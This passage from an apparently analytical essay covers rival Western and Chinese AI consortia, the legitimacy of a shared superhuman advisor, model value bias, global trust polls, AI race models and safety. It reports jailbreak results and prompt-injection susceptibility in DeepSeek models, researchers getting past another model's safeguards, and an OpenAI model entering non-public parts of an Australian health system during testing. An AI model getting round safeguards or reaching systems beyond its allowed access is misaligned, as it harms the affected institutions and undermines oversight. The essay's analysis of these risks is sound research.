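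Now suppose a rival advisor, whose owners have lent the country little and want its friendship, recommends the larger cancellation. If the minister thinks it also has a 50% chance of being slanted, but in the debtor's favour, the two recommendations offset each other, and the minister is back to a 50% chance that the smaller cancellation is enough. But if the rival recommended the smaller cancellation, against its owners' interests, the minister could be certain that it was enough, assuming that honest advisors never make mistakes. The rival therefore adds most to the Western advisor's credibility when the two agree. When they disagree, the debtor can choose the answer it prefers.

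Both sides could check the arithmetic and compare the forecasts with the country's tax and export records. The debtor could also ask the rival's system how its answer changes if growth is slower, and the creditors could do the same with their own. But neither could question the other's system or rule out hidden instructions. Ten years later, they could see how the chosen plan had turned out, but not how the other plan would have.

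The creditors would complain that the rival was being generous with their money. The rival might also favor its own bloc's lenders. China is a major lender to poor countries, so a Chinese advisor might recommend large cancellations of Western loans and small ones of Chinese loans.

Rival consortia would probably make each advisor less widely accepted than a single one would be. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that what legitimacy requires depends partly on which communities must accept an institution's authority. With a single advisor, creditors and debtors would have to argue about the same system and might agree on how to test it. With two, each bloc could accept its own and dismiss the other's, and neither advisor could settle a dispute between the blocs.

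A rival might still make the Western advisor more deserving of acceptance. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution's legitimacy depends on outsiders with different interests checking its information. A rival would have the skill and motive to expose a slanted forecast, but also a motive to invent faults. In the choice model, the chance to get a second answer would make the rival's offer more valuable, even to a state with reliable Western access.

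### Whose values and languages the models reflect

An advisor could favour rich countries because of what it learned in training, even if its owners never told it to. Most of the evidence comes from asking AI models opinion-survey questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral judgments to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a slight difference.

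This weakens the case for a second opinion. If advisors with rival owners had learned the same leanings, the finance minister could infer less from their agreement than the calculation above suggests.

Developing countries seem to fare no better. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared five GPT models with national surveys. All five expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and far from those common in much of the Global South. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models match public opinion adequately in only a few countries, but that changing the language of the question could shift their answers considerably.

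Research on this subject also gives little coverage to the poorest countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on 101 survey questions. Only one of its thirteen countries, Kenya, is in sub-Saharan Africa, and the Kenyan questions are in English.

Survey answers are an imperfect guide to a model's advice, since a model that answers questions about religion like a Swede might still work out a debt plan impartially. Bengio and colleagues propose a system meant to predict without adopting anyone's desires. In a system like that, the owners' choice of which questions to ask and which harms to avoid might matter more than the model's leanings.

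*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers seven tasks in fourteen African languages, and every model scored higher in English than its average across those languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but scored low in Wolof and Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 is old, and newer models probably do better. Senegal's finance ministry works in French, so the language gap might not affect its negotiations, but it would make it harder for Wolof speakers to question advice their government had accepted.

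### Whom people in developing countries trust

The Western advisor starts from a better position in the polls than the argument so far might suggest. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States in early 2025, asking whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) polled 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026 about their general views of China and the United States. The table adds trust in ChatGPT from *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which draws on 700 to 5,000 survey responses a month per brand in each country. Net trust is the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it.

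| Country | Trust US to regulate AI | Trust China to regulate AI | Trust own country to regulate AI | Favourable view of US / China | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 79% | 46% | 63% / 78% | 80 |
| Kenya | 62% | 61% | 54% | 63% / 76% | No figure |
| South Africa | 50% | 57% | 64% | 35% / 52% | 50 |
| Indonesia | 54% | 64% | 74% | 29% / 72% | 55 |
| India | 64% | 27% | 89% | 45% / 23% | 73 |
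| Brazil | 35% | 32% | 36% | 47% / 46% | 56 |
| Mexico | 24% | 38% | 50% | 40% / 59% | 48 |

ChatGPT is far more trusted in Nigeria or India than in the United States, where its net trust is only 18. Only 29% of Indonesians view the United States favourably, yet their net trust in ChatGPT is 55, up 11 points in a year. An American advisor could therefore win users in countries where the American government is unpopular.

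Many of these opinions may not be firm. In Kenya only 12% of adults had heard a lot about AI, and fewer than half had heard even a little. Overall views of a country can also change quickly. In 20 countries that Schulman and colleagues have tracked since 2023, many of them rich, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. In South Africa, 64% now say that China considers the interests of countries like theirs, while 42% say the United States does. All the figures in the table predate the June cut-off, so we can't tell from them whether it did any damage.

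The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people most trusted models from their own country, then Japanese ones, then American ones, while Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Most of those who distrusted American models used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Wide use of an advisor would therefore be poor evidence that people accepted its owners' right to run it.

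### A seat for every nation

At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, António Guterres called for every nation to have a seat at the table and said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The full text, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), shows that the table he meant was the UN's Global Dialogue, not WAICO. When the Dialogue opened in Geneva earlier that month, he had complained that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent".

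A seat in the Dialogue would not help the indebted country much, because the UN cannot make the creditors open their advisor to inspection. The country would need to be able to put its own questions to the advisor, have inspectors it trusts test the system, and challenge the system's aims. The creditors could grant all this and still keep control of the advisor.

One objection is that good results may be enough to make an advisor legitimate. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are not democratic and nobody agreed to them under fair conditions. This is persuasive where people can see the results quickly. If an advisor identifies a crop disease and the treatment works, a farmer has little reason to ask who sits on its board. The argument is less persuasive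 for advice on debt, where the results take ten years and reasonable people disagree about what a good result is. It is also less persuasive for an excluded state, which may not get the good results at all.

Another objection is that governments do not always speak for their people. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government without legitimacy cannot pass any on by consenting. Elected governments can also act selfishly, as when a finance minister prefers whichever plan leaves the hardest years to the next government. The Nigerian figures fit this worry, since far fewer Nigerians trust their own country to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. But 89% of Indians trust their own country to do so. Excluding a government also does not give its citizens a voice. Owners could reduce the problem by also letting universities, journalists and campaign groups test the advisor and publish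 what they find.

Admitting repressive states might also reduce other countries' trust in the advisor. The UN Commission on Human Rights lost its credibility because its members included notorious abusers, such as Libya, which chaired it in 2003. Buchanan and Keohane reject requiring every state's consent because that would give tyrannies a veto. They also doubt that the consent of democracies is enough, because democracies tend to be richer and may neglect the world's poorest people. The owners could avoid part of this problem by giving repressive governments access to the advisor but no control over it. Such a government could get advice on malaria or debt and read the inspectors' reports, but it couldn't vote on which requests the advisor refuses.

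### The same tests for a Chinese-led body

WAICO has no advisor, so the tests can only apply to one that it or another Chinese-led body might run later. Such an advisor might do better on consent than a Western one that excluded developing states, since Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa are all democracies and WAICO members. But it would lack the consent of India, Japan and the European Union. It would easily pass the test of comparative benefit for states with no other advisor.

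Human rights would be a harder test. In CEIAS's collection of comments, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China's idea of cyber sovereignty leaves governments largely unconstrained by human rights law. If members such as Russia and Belarus used the advisor to find dissidents, and the organisation let them continue, it would fail that test.

WAICO has done poorly on openness so far, since public accounts omit its voting rule and budget. Buchanan and Keohane would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld such information, but WAICO is less than five months old, so it is too early to apply that test. Chinese companies are more open than most American ones in one important respect, since outsiders can download models such as Kimi K3 and test them for as long as they like. If China published its advisor in the same way, the finance minister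 could have engineers check it for a slant, though they could not tell from the file what data it was trained on.

China's draft export controls make such a release doubtful, which bears on integrity. Xinhua reports that WAICO's founding agreement promises AI that benefits all humanity. If China kept the advisor for itself or gave members a weaker version, it would contradict that promise. If it offered only hosted access, a country in debt to China would have as much reason to doubt the Chinese advisor's terms as the country in the example had to doubt the Western advisor's.

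## What rival consortia would do to a superhuman advisor's safety

Rival advisors could check each other's answers, but their owners would have a reason to rush and cut testing short. Researchers modelled races like this mathematically before WAICO or Pax Silica existed. Their models help identify when competition makes developers reckless and when a leader can prevent that by sharing what it knows.

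### A race in which the winner sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

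The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

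se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams (n) and with enmity (e), and falls as µ grows, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

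| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

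A team with no competitors would have no reason to cut corners on safety, so the arrival of a second team is the most dangerous step. But excluding developing states would not create that second team, because China already builds frontier models. If the excluded states joined China's consortium, there would still be two. A third consortium, perhaps of middle powers, would raise the risk from 50% to 67% if the teams were hostile and knew nothing about capability.

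Exclusion seems more likely to increase enmity (e). If it raised e from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk for two teams that know each other's capabilities would rise from 42% to 48%. The size of that increase is invented, and nobody can measure e for real governments.

### How well the race fits two blocs

Parts of the model fit a contest over a superhuman advisor. An advisor that helped someone start a pandemic would harm both blocs, whichever owned it. Being first would also be valuable if the advisor could help its owners build its successor.

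The model assumes that all teams draw their capability from the same range, which is a poor fit here because the United States has far more AI compute than China. A lead lets the winner be careful. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead reduces that chance to 20%. Developing states would add little to China's compute, so the American lead would probably not shrink much if they joined China.

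The model also gives everything to the team that finishes slightly ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, call a race more decisive when a small lead brings a larger chance of victory, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. An advisor that finished second would still have users, as the Chinese models do now, so this race might be less decisive than the one Armstrong and colleagues describe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states may take fewer risks when they learn they are far apart, and more when they learn they are close.

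Armstrong and colleagues assume that complete precautions remove all danger. No developer of a superhuman system could count on that, so the paper's percentages are not forecasts. The most useful result for two blocs is the effect of enmity, because more enmity never makes the race safer in any version of the model.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Teams in that model cannot make deals. In their draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing some of its knowledge.

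In their model, two states compete over many periods, and one starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they race from then on. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains useful knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

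In one numerical example, both states keep the deal when the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard breaks the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more, the leader breaks it because it no longer fears the laggard enough to share in return for restraint. The deal also depends on high stakes. The example sets the harm to the loser at 4 per period, and if that falls to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it has too little to fear from a race.

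When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even if the leader shares nothing. No agreement can prevent a race if those discoveries are worth a lot.

Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. It can survive, for example, when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful, because secret research would then probably hurt the laggard more than it helped.

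Paying the laggard can fail where sharing knowledge would work. If the leader pays but keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will not agree to the deal. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another way to compensate a laggard. Using a superhuman advisor would not necessarily teach a state how to build one, so hosted access would probably have the same weakness as money, though this is an inference.

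China fits the role of laggard much better than Kenya. Kenya cannot threaten to build a superhuman advisor, so the leader gains nothing from Kenya's promise not to build one. Kenya might still benefit if stronger laggards negotiated terms that applied to everyone. Stafford and Trager argue that the nuclear powers offered civilian help because several states were close to building a bomb, and the resulting treaty covered states that were far from building one.

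### When sharing makes the race worse

Helping a laggard catch up is sometimes dangerous. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they fully understand it. Each can choose a powerful version, which makes it more likely to win but also makes a disaster for both more likely, or a weaker and safer one.

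If enmity is moderate, the laggard tends to take risks only once it has caught up, so help from the leader makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it takes risks while it is behind and becomes more careful when it catches up, so help makes the race safer. A Western owner would therefore need to know how hostile and how capable China was to judge whether sharing was wise.

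Even safety research can backfire if a leader shares it too early. In one of their examples, with low enmity, neither state deploys the technology while one is ahead if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment safer but a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying the technology.

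Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that developers should keep safety research secret, because hostile states may already be deploying the dangerous version, in which case any improvement helps. In other cases, they suggest that it is sometimes better to wait to share the research until it makes a powerful technology much safer. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they find that reducing enmity never increases the risk. This gives the Western owners a reason not to exclude states needlessly, although refusing Kenya access would probably affect relations with China much less than chip controls do.

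### How careful Chinese developers are

A Chinese-led advisor could be dangerous even without a race if its developers used weaker safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found their safeguards weak. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Agents running on that model were twelve times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

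The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so it is hardly neutral. But DeepSeek published the model, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests. A greater weakness is that the results date from September 2025, and Chinese developers have released much stronger models since.

One of those developers, Moonshot, has reduced a model's capability in order to limit misuse. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the model it released is still far better at hacking than the previous one.

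The decision is still some evidence against the racing model, since Moonshot weakened its product while competing with other laboratories. Its method also suits an open-weight model better than refusal training does, because users can fairly easily remove refusals from a downloaded model. They can also restore the missing knowledge, but that takes more skill and data.

Chinese institutions have also started to plan for more serious dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework recommending limits on models' dangerous abilities. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee included loss of human control in its national framework of AI risks. Neither document is binding. China's binding rules for public chatbots deal largely with what the chatbots may say, and WAICO has no known power to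 stop a dangerous project.

China's shortage of chips could make its consortium less careful, because thorough testing takes compute that developers could otherwise use for training. Members that had joined because they lacked an advisor would also want one soon, and might press China to release it early. These are inferences, since nobody has yet seen a consortium face this choice.

### Accidents, theft and inspection

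A split could also prevent each bloc from learning about the other's mistakes. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed.

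Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If a Western advisor got into a health system in Iran or Russia, the government might well think it was under attack. The advisor's owners might also be slower to admit the mistake to a rival bloc, so developers there could repeat it. Aircraft makers, by contrast, learn from crashes of planes they did not build because investigators usually publish their findings.

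An excluded bloc would also have more reason to steal the advisor. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that accusations of AI theft already add to the mistrust between the two countries. A stolen advisor might be less safe than the original. Bengio and colleagues' design depends partly on how developers prepare the training data, and a rival that trained its own model on the advisor's answers would copy the answers without that preparation. A thief who took the model file would have the honest predictor, but could remove the check that makes it withhold dangerous answers.

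Without joint inspection, each bloc would also have to guess how careful the other was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safer when they know less about capability, but every team can work out how much safety the others will choose, which real developers can't do. If the Western owners knew China was close behind but couldn't see its tests, they might assume it was doing very few and reduce their own. Inspectors could correct that mistake without revealing how to build the advisor, at least if both sides agreed on what the inspectors could see.

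### The risks of letting more states in

Inclusion has its own dangers, which depend heavily on what members receive. Suppose each site with a copy of the advisor's model file has a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year. With forty sites, about one for each member of a body the size of WAICO, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 33%. The wartime atomic project had far fewer sites to guard, yet the spy Klaus Fuchs still leaked its bomb designs.

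Hosted access avoids most of this danger, though a member could still train its own model on the advisor's answers. Hosted access would also let more people try to misuse the advisor, for example to find dissidents or design a weapon. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards within days of its release. Each new government with access could bring more such attempts, from its own officials or from people who had broken into their accounts.

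More users would find more faults as well. An advisor might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hausa, and testers in Nigeria would be more likely to notice. Kenya already takes part in international tests of models in Swahili. Owners who gave such testers early access could fix problems before a wider release.

The safety case for excluding states also depends on there being no substitute. If a comparable open-weight model appeared three months later, anyone who wanted to misuse an advisor could wait and use that model unmonitored. If the owners stayed years ahead, exclusion would prevent misuse for longer, but it would also harm the excluded states more. Hosted access with identity checks, a limit on dangerous requests and outside inspectors would keep most of the protection while giving those states useful advice.

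### Two advisors that check each other

Having two advisors could reduce one kind of risk. Suppose each gives a dangerously wrong answer to one question in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one question in 10,000. A government that acted only when they agreed would avoid nearly all the bad advice, though it would sometimes ignore good advice.

Rival advisors would probably make some of the same mistakes. If each were wrong 1% of the time, and a tenth of those errors came from a shared flaw, such as the same false claims in their training data, both would be wrong about eleven times in 10,000. Chinese and American models already give similar answers to survey questions. Theft would make the problem worse, because a rival advisor trained on the Western one's answers would also learn its errors.

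A second advisor also does nothing to stop the first from helping a terrorist. A careful government can protect itself by checking that both advisors agree, but someone looking for a weapon needs only one of them to answer. If each had a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe, having both would raise the total chance to about 2%.

The Western owners could pay a separate team to build the second advisor with different data and methods, and let developing states choose who ran it. This would provide much of the checking that a rival bloc's advisor would, but without a race. However, a finance minister who distrusted the owners might also distrust a second advisor they had paid for.

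### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Stafford and Trager are more optimistic, because states that can see what a rival is doing can enforce a bargain.

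On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Six days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

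Bessent wanted the talks to go further, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange would be closer to the sharing that Stafford and colleagues study, and their warning about half-finished safety research would apply to it. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing.

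The alert channel is still mostly a plan. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes found that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after a warning. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. For a hotline to help in that case, the side receiving the call would have to believe the other's explanation.

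Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on basic safety limits, but neither government appears to have published any. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) noted that the two countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls continued.

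These talks could reduce enmity, which both groups of modellers consider helpful, and they do not depend on whether developing states have access to anyone's AI. But the channel connects only Washington and Beijing. Kenya uses both American and Chinese technology, and neither government appears to have promised to pass a warning on to it.
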